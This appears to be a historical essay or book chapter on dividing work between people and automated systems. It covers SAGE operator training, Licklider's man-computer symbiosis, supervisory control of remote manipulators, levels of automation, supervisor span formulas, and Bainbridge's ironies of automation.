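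The students coped with the problem however difficult the researchers made it. According to Baum, they did better than the professional crews the researchers had observed in the field. Chapman reports that the crews came to handle several times their original load. They learned to tell important information from unimportant and found shortcuts in their procedures. For example, a crew might stop plotting every position of an airliner that was clearly on course. Chapman attributed the learning to realistic practice and knowledge of results, but he described no crew that had one without the other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

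The crews' gains make it harder to divide work according to current performance. They used the same equipment throughout, yet a designer who measured them in the first week would have greatly underestimated what they could do by the last. In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, Chapman, Kennedy and colleagues (1959) concluded that complex systems need operational flexibility and that people's ability to learn can provide it. SAGE's program could not learn, and Benington estimated that each of its 75,000 instructions had cost $25 to $75 to write.

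The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers computed the flights in advance, so the attackers could not react to the defense, and worked out the results of fights between interceptors and bombers by hand. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's account of the experiments, describes psychologists who struggled to keep their distance from their subjects because they constantly had to intervene in the system they were observing. Some of what the crews achieved may have depended on these interventions. Nobody tested whether a trained manual crew could have matched SAGE.

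### Training the crews in the field

The Air Force was impressed enough to ask RAND for a version that working crews could use. This became the System Training Program, which RAND first installed at Boron, California, in August 1954. Technicians recorded simulated flights on film, and a machine at the radar station turned the film into blips on the crew's own scopes. Baum notes one obvious flaw, which was that the machine could not remove an aircraft from the scope after the crew had shot it down.

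The equipment failed its first field trial but, after modifications, passed a second in August 1955. By May 1956, seven air divisions had the program, and each received two new exercises a month, which RAND designed around the division's own air traffic and training needs. RAND had also agreed in May 1955 to train crews for SAGE and maintain its computer programs. The part of RAND that did this work split off as SDC in 1957.

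Automation had not reduced the need for trained people. Marzocco wrote in the SDC history that replacing manual air defense with SAGE increased the number of personnel, required more skill from each of them and made teamwork more important. His employer sold the training and so had an interest in this claim, but its hiring plans are consistent with his account. It expected to need about 500 programmers in early 1958 just to install the programs at SAGE sites. Some of the human work had moved from plotting aircraft to writing and correcting the programs that plotted them.

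SAGE operators could also practice against simulated raids at the consoles they used every day. The system's designers could feed in simulated aircraft at the radar sites, and Israel pushed for a program that would create them inside the computer and mix them with real traffic.

### Exercises in place of an attack

No bomber had attacked the country SAGE defended by the time the Air Force shut down its computers in January 1984, so the evidence about how it would have performed comes from tests and exercises. Aircraft flew about 5,000 sorties against the experimental versions, with American bombers playing the enemy. Jacobs concedes that nobody could derive an acceptable measure of the system's value from such contrived scenarios. The testers could only compare each basic function with what the experimental sector had achieved, which would not reveal a weakness the system shared with that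 sector.

Early tests of jamming, in which an attacker drowns out radar echoes with strong radio signals, were misleading. The jamming seemed to have little effect, and the engineers took some time to discover that the bomber's antenna was sending most of its energy toward the ground. They worked around this by having the bomber circle with one wing low, so that its belly faced the radar, and later designed a better antenna.

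Ordinary air traffic gave the operators real practice in tracking and identification. They could only rehearse committing weapons against a mass attack, the decision the designers had deliberately kept for people.

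## Licklider's 1960 plan for people and computers thinking together

J. C. R. Licklider had worked on air defense before he criticized how it used people. In 1951 he joined the MIT study that led to Lincoln Laboratory. He later recalled that the study needed "one psychologist and 20 physicists" (Aspray and Norberg, 1988, *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*). He then helped set up a group at the laboratory, half psychologists and half electrical engineers, to work on presenting information to operators.

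By November 1958, Licklider was telling the Air Force that SAGE was a poor model for its future systems. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes his complaint that SAGE used its many operators mainly for tasks that had proved impractical for the computer. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, repeated the criticism without naming SAGE. He wrote that older machines had extended a person's arm or eye, while the person supplied the direction. In large computer-centered systems, the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped", because they did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He called such systems semi-automatic, meaning that they were intended to be fully automatic but fell short.

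This describes the leftover principle as a failure. It is an incomplete account of SAGE, because the designers had chosen to keep people in charge of committing weapons.

### What he meant by symbiosis

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary, and the tree needs the insect for pollination, so neither species can manage without the other. By "man-computer symbiosis" he meant a similarly close cooperation, in real time, in which people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work. He said no such partnership existed yet.

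A programmer in 1960 had to foresee every alternative, and the computer stopped when it met one the programmer had missed. One of Licklider's two aims was for computers to help earlier, while a person was still working out what the problem was. The person would proceed by guided trial and error, and the computer would expose flaws in the reasoning or turn up unexpected results.

The other aim was speed. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints twenty feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic worth simulating, and by then the battle is over. Licklider had met such delays himself at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the consulting firm he joined in 1957, when he moved one of his models from an analog computer to a cheap digital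 one. He told Aspray and Norberg that the analog machine had solved the problem 30 times a second while he turned the knobs and watched, whereas the digital one took two and a half days.

### Timing his own work

Licklider's evidence that a partnership would help came from a study of himself. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work, like those made of manual jobs in factories, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records, so he kept them in less detail than he had planned.

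Licklider spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understood speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that he often chose what to attempt based on whether the clerical work was feasible.

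If preparation does take 85 of every 100 hours of work, a computer that did it all instantly would cut the total to 15 hours, and the same person could work through six to seven times as many problems. If the computer still needed a tenth of the original preparation time, the total would be 23.5 hours and the gain a little over fourfold. Licklider didn't offer numbers like these, but he concluded that machines could do most of the preparation better than people, provided that engineers could make them cope with varied tasks in an unpredictable order.

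The 85 percent is weak evidence, though. Licklider called the sampling inadequate, and he hoped his pattern was not typical but feared it was. He didn't publish the hours behind the percentage or say how he sorted them. He was also hardly a neutral observer, since Kita dates Licklider's first written proposal for a "man-machine system for thinking" to August of the same summer.

The line between preparing and thinking is doubtful too. In the 1988 interview Licklider described helping a student, Jerry Elkind, whose data filled a hundred or so sheets of graph paper. Nobody could see a pattern in the stack. They marked each point with a heavy blob, spread the sheets across the floor of a building and looked down from a mezzanine, and the pattern was obvious. But he added that in such work you knew how it would come out before you had quite finished. So some of the thinking probably took place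 during the plotting, and a person who hands the plotting to a machine may lose some of that thinking.

### Who would do what

Licklider expected the contributions of people and computers to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly. For example, a person and a computer might both find relevant precedents, and the computer might then suggest the course the person already favored. This complicates function allocation, which starts from functions that a designer can assign to one or the other.

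For the operations he could separate, Licklider described people's contributions as approximate and fallible, "but leading". People would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses and think of possible mechanisms. They would decide what counted as a good answer and judge the computer's work by that standard. They would also handle very improbable situations and fill in wherever the computer had no suitable routine.

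The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data. It would run simulations, plot graphs in whatever form the person asked for, and do the other clerical work between decisions. It would make elementary evaluations of proposed actions when there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It would also play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern matching, doing as much of each as was worthwhile.

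Licklider does not cite the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues, but his division of work between people and computers largely overlaps with the report's eleven statements.

| The 1951 statement | Licklider's position in 1960 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People detect fainter light and sound | Not discussed | None to assess |
| People perceive patterns better | People lead, and computers help where it pays | Yes |
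| People improvise and are flexible | People can reprogram themselves as new information arrives | Yes |
| People store more for long periods and recall what is relevant | People remember that a relevant paper exists; computers store and retrieve part of the literature | Partial |
| People reason inductively | People form hypotheses and computers test them | Yes |
| People exercise judgment | People set criteria and evaluate; computers make elementary evaluations | Yes |
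| Machines respond faster and apply force smoothly | Computers are very fast; force not discussed | On speed |
| Machines do routine tasks better | Computers do all the work that programmers can make routine | Yes |
| Machines store briefly and erase completely | Not compared with people | None to assess |
| Machines compute and reason deductively | Computers work out the consequences of assumptions | Yes |
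| Machines do many things at once | People have many parallel channels; computers do one or a few elementary operations at a time | No |

Licklider and the 1951 group agreed on judgment, flexibility and routine, but their agreement is better evidence of what engineering psychologists believed than of what people and computers could do. Licklider belonged to the same small profession as the group, and he introduced his contrast between people and computers by remarking that others had said it in various ways. He didn't test it.

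Licklider divided two of the human abilities more finely than the 1951 group had. The group treated long-term memory as a single human strength. In Licklider's plan, people would supply the hunch that, say, somebody had done relevant work around 1947, and computers would do some of the storage. He thought computers would hold mainly numerical results and references, because storing even a fair part of a technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, billions of dollars. He also split judgment, giving computers the evaluations that a statistical formula could handle. In both cases, a designer could assign part of an ability to a computer before any computer had all of it.

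### The disagreement about parallel work

Fitts's 1951 group and Licklider seem to disagree about whether people or machines are better at doing many things at once. The 1951 group favored machines. Licklider favored people, whose nervous systems have very many channels active at the same time, and described computers as limited to one or a few elementary operations at a time.

Much of the conflict disappears because they were counting different things. Fitts and colleagues counted activities that need attention and explicitly left out automatic processes such as breathing, while Licklider counted pathways in the nervous system. He also called people "narrow-band devices", meaning that they take in and give out information slowly. This is compatible with the 1951 group's view that people can attend to only one demanding problem at a time.

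Fitts's group and Licklider also had different machines in mind. The group's 1951 statement covered complex machines in general, and one of the group's examples was a telephone exchange, which connects many calls at once. Licklider meant the digital computers of 1960, although he wanted one fast computer to divide its time among many users so that it appeared to serve them all at once.

The 1951 version is more useful for dividing up jobs. A designer assigns tasks, and if two tasks both need a controller's full attention, the millions of signals in the controller's brain don't help the controller do both at once. Licklider's version may explain why people were good at recognizing patterns, but he didn't make that connection.

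### An interim of "10 or 500" years

Licklider did not expect his division of labor to be permanent. In the August 1957 manuscript that Kita found among his papers, he had already written that there was little reason to confine either the person or the machine to what first appeared to be its zone. In 1960 he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most functions then considered exclusively human. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and making similar errors.

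Licklider observed that people give computers steps to follow but give one another goals. He expected computers eventually to devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, so that even within the partnership people would have less to do because they would no longer have to specify the steps.

Licklider conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. Before then, he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

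The forecast is nearly worthless as a date, since almost any outcome would fit it. The concession about roles is more definite. Licklider justified the partnership by what it could achieve before machines overtook people, and he didn't promise people a lasting place in it. He claimed that the partnership would be much more effective than a person alone. Complementarity also requires it to be more effective than the machine alone. Licklider didn't need to claim this in 1960, when no computer could do the whole job, and his forecast implies that it would one day be false for most intellectual work.

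Ivan Sutherland, a computer graphics researcher, drew the harsher conclusion, predicting that interest in people and machines working together would give way to interest in computers that sensed and acted on the world directly. In 1964 he had succeeded Licklider as director of the Information Processing Techniques Office, the Pentagon's office for funding computer research. Kita quotes him on a planned laboratory in which a computer would help mathematicians prove theorems they could not prove unaided. Sutherland said the laboratory would be useless if someone built a machine that proved new theorems by itself.

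Sutherland's argument is sound for proving theorems, but it leaves open who decides which theorems are worth proving. Licklider gives people most of their roles because they perform them better than machines, a reason that no longer applies once a machine outperforms them. Setting goals may be different, because a system is supposed to serve somebody's purposes, and a machine's skill at reaching a goal is not in itself a reason to let it choose the goal. Licklider could have defended a permanent human role on this basis, but he wrote only that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years".

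### Leaving the rare events to people

The human role of handling very improbable situations could fail well before the interim ends. Licklider considered it one of the operator's most important functions in the systems of his day, because the probabilities of many unlikely events often add up to far too much to neglect. Suppose a system is subject to 1,000 different emergencies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day. On average, one of them will happen every ten days, but any particular one will happen only about once in 27 years, so an operator may never have seen it before.

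Licklider also wanted people to fill the gaps in the computer's program, which brings back the leftover principle that his plan began by criticizing. His operators would have an advantage over those in a semi-automatic system, because they would be directing the work and should know what was going on when the computer ran out of routines. But they could still lack practice, since each routine that programmers added would leave them fewer gaps to fill.

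Assigning these events to people assumes that they can still handle them. The 1951 group had already raised doubts about this when it warned about pilots losing manual skill. Licklider listed what symbiosis would require in computer memory, programming languages, displays and speech recognition, but included nothing for keeping people's skills in use. Bainbridge took up that problem in 1983.

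## Supervisory control and the operator as planner and monitor

Licklider's partnership depended on a quick exchange between a person and a computer. In the early 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at MIT, studied a task that made such an exchange physically impossible: operating a mechanical arm on the Moon from a control room on Earth. They proposed giving the arm its own computer, which the operator would direct from time to time. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a machine runs the process while a person sets its goals, watches it and occasionally overrides it. Engineers came to use supervisory control in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft too, where distance was not the problem.

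### Why direct control fails across a delay

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the effect of a movement at least 2.6 seconds after making it. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the round trip at five to six seconds if the signal passes through a relay satellite.

Suppose the mechanical hand moves at 2 centimeters a second and the round trip takes 3 seconds. If the operator stops the hand on seeing it reach a block, it stops 6 centimeters past the block. The operator reverses it, sees no response, reverses it harder and overshoots in the other direction. Some manipulators also push back on the operator's hand with the force that the remote hand meets. Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on research needs for work in space, that under a delay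 this continuous push arrives late and makes the process unstable.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple task with and without a delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks and found that most operators adopted an effective strategy without prompting. They made a movement, waited for the picture to catch up and then made the next movement, a strategy engineers call "move and wait".

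The strategy makes the cost of a delay predictable, since each wait takes about one delay plus a moment to react. If T₀ is the time the task takes without a delay, N the number of waits, d the delay and r the reaction time, then roughly

T = T₀ + N(d + r)

For example, a task that takes 8 seconds without a delay and needs ten waits will take about 40 seconds with a 3-second delay and a 0.2-second reaction time.

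McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tried much longer delays. Three operators, one of them McCandlish, turned knobs to steer a pair of fingers on a computer screen, pick up a block and lower it into a hole 0.07 inch wider than the block. The simulated arm also responded sluggishly, as if the load were heavy. Each operator completed ten runs at each delay, with these averages across the three:

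| Delay (seconds) | Time to finish (seconds) | Commands sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 21 |
| 3.2 | 122 | 26 |
| 8.0 | 180 | 28 |
| 12.8 | 259 | 30 |

Each extra second of delay added about 14 seconds to the completion time, which matches the formula for an operator who waits about 14 times. McCandlish had told the operators to send as few commands as possible and not to hurry, so they could probably have finished faster. At the longest delay, the job was hard enough that a visiting audience applauded one operator for finishing it.

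Black tested the strategy on a real arm that could move and turn in every direction. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran one videotape through two recorders 26.25 inches apart, with the first recording and the second playing back. In 360 trials, three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long. Black called the round number a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different factor.

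All of Black's operators adopted move-and-wait, although nobody had suggested it. The delay hurt precise work most, and the final positioning of the object took up a larger share of the total time than without a delay. Waiting was also difficult because the operators had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds, and their breathing alone could move it.

### Giving the remote machine some control of its own

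Most of the waits come from small corrections. If the mechanical hand has touch sensors and a computer, the operator can send one instruction to grasp the block, and the computer can close the fingers until they meet resistance. The instruction still takes over a second to arrive, but the corrections no longer travel to Earth and back. Sheridan adds that local control helps even when there is no delay, because a machine can react faster than a distant person when it is about to hit something or drop what it is holding.

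An undersea manipulator at MIT in the late 1970s shows how an operator could instruct such a machine. To teach it to unscrew a nut, the operator placed its hand on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The operator then recorded a half turn and entered a short pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program went back and turned it again. Once the operator saved these steps, one button ran them all, and the computer adjusted the positions to wherever the next nut was.

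McCandlish ran an early test of whether local control helped. Two of the operators could use three small programs at the remote end. One grasped and lifted the block, one lowered it and searched for the hole, and one set it down and let go. With a delay of 12.8 seconds, each operator needed about a third fewer commands. One used 21 instead of 30, and the other used 16 instead of 24. However, the programs did not save time overall. One operator took 207 seconds with them and 210 without, and the other took 286 seconds with them and 230 without. With no delay, the programs made the task about 50 percent slower, which irritated both operators.

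The operators still said that the programs were very useful at the long delay, and McCandlish thought the operators looked less strained. So in this experiment supervisory control saved effort and attention rather than time. The programs stopped the arm before each step, and the operators kept pausing to see whether the last step had worked. The experiment had only two operators and three rather crude programs, so it cannot show how much time better programs would have saved.

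After a few sessions, one of the two had come to depend on the programs, and he later objected to working without them at the long delay. Yet he did slightly better by hand than he had before he first used them.

Engineers also reduced the waiting while keeping the operator in direct control. A computer at the operator's end predicts where the arm will go and draws it as a stick figure over the delayed picture. The operator sees the expected result of a movement at once and can make several movements before stopping to check. Sheridan reports that this worked for a model of a manipulator arm, though nobody had yet done it for an arm attached to a moving vehicle. The drawing relies on the computer's model of the arm and its surroundings, so an unexpected obstacle would appear only in the delayed picture.

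### The supervisor's five roles

*Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, as Chapanis did with the levers for wheels and flaps. They then modeled the operator and the machine as a single loop, in which each responds to the other. In the third phase, computers began helping operators make decisions and carrying out those decisions.

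By February 1983 the third phase was far enough along for nine specialists to meet in Florida and discuss how to study it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the definition from that meeting. In supervisory control, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer senses the process and acts on it. The specialists admitted that they knew little about how best to allocate functions between people and computers, but government and industry were adopting the technology anyway.

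Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The start-up of a polymer plant illustrates each role. The plant has many controllers, each holding one quantity, such as a temperature, at a value called its set point. Nimmo (2007), in *What is a supervisory system?*, explains that the polymer's properties change during start-up, so the set points have to change too. Operators used to adjust them by hand and often overcorrected, which disturbed the process further. By the early 1970s, computers could make the adjustments.

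The supervisor of such a plant plans by deciding how fast to raise production and which temperatures would be unsafe. The supervisor then teaches the computer by giving it the set points for each rate of production. While the computer runs the start-up, the supervisor monitors by comparing the readings with what they should be at that stage. If a valve sticks, the supervisor intervenes, perhaps by holding production steady and taking over that valve's controller. Afterward the supervisor learns from the record of the start-up and changes the set points for the next one.

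Nimmo uses "supervisory control" to mean a computer directing the controllers, whereas Sheridan uses it to mean a person directing the computer. Both uses fit the plant, where a person directs a computer that directs simpler devices.

As the computer improves, the five roles shrink at different rates. The supervisor can plan in larger steps and teach in less detail, as the operator of the undersea arm could after saving the steps for removing a nut. Interventions become rarer, but the process still runs all day, so monitoring takes up a larger share of the job. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that people monitor poorly, and airline pilots later gave investigators many examples of failed monitoring and late takeovers.

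Sheridan and Hennessy thought that people would always do part of the planning. They concluded that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. This is closer to a definition than a finding, since a system in which nobody could set subgoals would no longer count as supervisory control. It doesn't rule out engineers building such a system.

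### Ten levels of automation

A designer who divides functions between people and machines still has to decide how the two will share a decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their arms, and their scale of ten levels became the best-known part of the report. In paraphrase, the levels are:

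| Level | How the person and the computer share a decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the computer an action to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also recommends an option, which the person can ignore |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
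| 6 | The computer chooses an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

If the operator isn't paying attention, at level 5 the computer does nothing because it is waiting for approval, while at level 6 it goes ahead. Level 5 is therefore safer when a wrong action would be worse than a late one, and level 6 is safer when the reverse is true. A rule that assigns the decision to either "the person" or "the machine" would not distinguish between the two levels.

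One system can also be at several levels at once. SAGE was at about level 2 when its computer showed officers their options for an interception, and nearer to level 4 when it chose a course for an operator to read to the pilot.

The scale measures different things at different levels. The lower levels differ in who chooses and who can refuse, while levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told afterward. The numbers rank the levels but do not measure the distance between them, so it makes no sense to call a system at level 8 twice as automated as one at level 4.

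### Four stages of a task

The ten levels describe a decision, but a machine can also help before and after it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer chooses a level of automation for each stage separately.

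The Zero Reader, the cockpit computer of about 1950, was highly automated in the first three stages. It took in the readings, combined them and worked out the changes of bank and pitch, and the pilot only moved the controls. A remote arm that copies the operator's hand automates only the movement, and the operator does all the looking and deciding. A scale that gave each system a single number could put both somewhere in the middle, although the two operators need quite different skills.

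The stages also make it possible to automate much of a job without handing over the decision. For instance, a computer might collect and analyze readings from a whole chemical plant while the supervisor decides whether to shut the plant down. This resembles the division Licklider wanted. But a supervisor who sees only the computer's analysis may have no independent way to notice that it is wrong.

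### What the scales leave out

The most sweeping objection comes from Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on human error and automation. According to de Winter and Dodou, Dekker and Woods reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and that a designer can therefore replace one with the other without changing the rest of the job. Automation gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody expected. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how automated systems can work well with people as members of a team, instead of asking who does what.

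Parasuraman and his co-authors accept much of the premise. They write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can leave the operator with new work to coordinate. Unlike Dekker and Woods, they think a designer can still choose a level of automation, provided that the designer considers how each level would affect the operator, how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. That seems reasonable, since somebody has to decide whether a computer will wait for approval. But the designer also has to predict how the operator's work will change, and neither the levels nor the stages help much with that.

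Another complaint is that a designer picks a level once, while the best arrangement may change from minute to minute. The systems engineer William Rouse asked why a task that either a person or a computer could do acceptably should belong permanently to one of them. In dynamic allocation, the system moves tasks between them during the work, for example by giving the computer more to do when the operator is busy. De Winter and Dodou describe a 2008 system that estimated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, then held back messages until the driver could cope with them. They doubt that such detailed calculations would hold up in real traffic and argue that models of this kind gain precision by giving up generality.

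The levels and stages also describe one person and one machine. They don't cover how often the person needs to check the machine, or how many other machines the person could supervise between checks.

### How many machines one person can supervise

A person can supervise several machines only if none of them needs constant attention. In another of McCandlish's experiments, operators working with a 3.2-second delay saw the screen for only about a seventh of the time, in glimpses of 0.6 seconds. They took an average of 114 seconds to place the block, compared with 90 seconds when they could see the screen throughout. Sheridan expected a single control station to be able to supervise many remote robots.

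Researchers in robotics later estimated the number with a formula:

machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to get it working properly again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other machines the supervisor can attend to while that machine works alone. Adding 1 for that machine gives the total number the supervisor can handle.

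If each machine can work alone for 20 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 4 minutes of attention (its interaction time), one supervisor can handle 20/4 + 1 = 6 machines. Spending 4 minutes on each of the six takes 24 minutes, so the supervisor returns to the first just as its 20 minutes alone run out. If engineers extend the neglect time to 200 minutes, the number of machines rises to 200/4 + 1 = 51.

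The supervisor is fully busy in both cases, so a wider span leaves less attention for each machine. Each machine gets 10 minutes an hour when there are six, and about 70 seconds when there are 51. If a fault occurs at a random moment while a machine is working alone, and no alarm sounds, the supervisor will find it after an average of 10 minutes with six machines and 100 minutes with 51. The better machines presumably have fewer faults, but each fault has, on average, ten times as long to do damage.

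The formula gives an upper limit, because it holds only if the machines need attention in turn and for the same length of time. In practice, two may need help at once. If the 20 and 4 minutes are averages and the actual times vary randomly around them (following an exponential distribution), standard queueing theory gives an average wait of nearly 6 minutes for each of six machines, even though the supervisor is idle about a fifth of the time. Adding machines to fill that idle time would make the waits longer.

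The formula also assumes that interaction time stays fixed as neglect time grows. A supervisor who returns after 200 minutes has more to catch up on than one who returns after 20. If catching up raises interaction time from 4 minutes to 10, the span falls from 51 to 21. The same applies to supervisors of AI agents, who may have to read everything an agent has done since they last looked.

Machines can also fail together. Nuclear Engineering International describes plans to run several small reactors from one control room, possibly with a single operator. Nobody had operated such reactors together, so researchers studying the plans looked at refineries, unmanned aircraft and remotely monitored intensive care units. If a storm cuts outside power to a site, every reactor there may need attention within the same few minutes. The operator's span has to allow for that moment, and basing it on the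 average neglect time in normal operation would make it far too wide.

Within these limits, the formula also gives the number of supervisors a group of machines needs. A fleet of 306 machines needs 51 supervisors if each can handle six machines, but only six supervisors if better machines let each handle 51. Keeping all 51 supervisors busy with the better machines would require a fleet of 2,601.

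## Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation makes the operator's job harder

The formula for how many machines one person can supervise assumes that the supervisor can correct a machine's problems on returning to it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted this. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator, partly because it removes the practice the operator needs for emergencies. The five-page paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

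Bainbridge called these problems ironies because the result is the opposite of what people would expect. Engineers automate a plant to replace human control, yet a more advanced control system may depend more on the operator who remains.

### The tasks that remain

A designer may try to remove the operator from the system because the designer regards operators as unreliable and inefficient. But Bainbridge thought designers' own mistakes could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She had no figures to offer, and people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them, because staff report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

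Designers who want to remove the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Bainbridge blamed this approach, known as the leftover principle, for most of the problems she described, because it can give the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

The operator's two remaining tasks are to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced.

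### Why taking over is hard

Studies had found that experienced operators can raise a process to a new temperature quickly and smoothly, with very few actions. When inexperienced operators try, the temperature swings above and below the target. The skill lies in judging how large a correction to make and when, and Bainbridge wrote that these refinements are especially likely to fade without practice. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore handle the process like a beginner.

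An operator who has just taken over cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from clumsy corrections, and has to make more corrections to undo the earlier ones. This happens when something is already wrong with the plant, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is likely to be less skilled and busier.

Operators also need to understand the process, because they have to work out their own strategy for an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone hasn't thought about since passing the exam. Operators gain this understanding by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practical exercises does little good.

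Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later operators would lack those skills. If so, people will be worse at backing up a machine than the first years of automation suggest, because the first operators learned the job before it was automated.

The operator also lacks a picture of the current state of the process. Bainbridge's earlier research had found that operators keep in their heads predictions and decisions they have worked out for later use, rather than raw readings. Building this picture takes time, and manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who is out of the control loop when an alarm sounds may have to act at once, on very little information.

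### Checking a computer that decides better

Bainbridge argued that monitoring is hard even when the operator only has to notice a fault and call for help rather than take over. She cited Mackworth's experiments as showing that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and the operator will not watch closely if the equipment has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

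Operators who monitor a process also need to know what readings to expect. In a batch process the correct temperature may change from minute to minute, so a steady reading can be a sign of trouble. Operators can call a supervisor, but this helps only if the supervisor has kept in practice.

Bainbridge's most serious objection was that even an alert, well-trained monitor "has been given an impossible task". Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If they can specify the decisions fully, a computer makes them faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies the criteria more accurately. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the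 engineers chose a computer because human judgment was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no good basis for rejecting one.

Knowing when to overrule a computer gets harder as the computer improves. Suppose a computer gets 99 percent of its yes-or-no decisions right, a person gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 decisions they will disagree about 108 times, and the computer will be right in 99 of those cases and the person in 9. If the person overrules the computer every time they disagree, accuracy falls to 90 percent. If engineers improve the computer to 99.9 percent, it will be right in about 111 disagreements for every one in which the person is right, up from 11.

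Bainbridge's argument has limits, some of which she stated as conditions. It applies to checks made in real time, and it is strongest where the only way to check a decision is to make it again. Often it is easier to check the result. A thermometer shows whether a controller is holding the temperature, even if nobody could follow its calculations, and mathematicians can use a program to verify a proof they could not have found. The argument also assumes that the operator and the computer have the same information. An operator who knows that a maintenance crew has just disconnected a sensor has good reason to overrule a computer that relies on it. As machines improve, a human checker becomes less useful as a second judge and has to depend more on tests of the result or on facts the machine lacks.

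Bainbridge also described the operator's job as boring but highly responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep the skills that responsibility requires. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Skill also gives workers status, and she noted that people whose work had been reduced to monitoring might insist on high pay as the last sign of that status.

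### The remedies and their difficulties

For each remedy, Bainbridge described what it could do and then found a further problem.

If operators must notice a rare event quickly, they need alarms, and perhaps alarms on the alarms. Without alarms, nobody in a large plant could find the right part of it in time, but dozens of flashing red lights confuse people. A screen could instead show each reading next to its correct range. However, a computer that can work out the range can also make the comparison, and operators will not watch the screen if the computer rarely fails.

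Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted the system to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously. Under strain, people's performance often declines gradually, whereas a machine stops suddenly, and some lists of human strengths counted this "graceful degradation" as an advantage. She advised designers not to copy it because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

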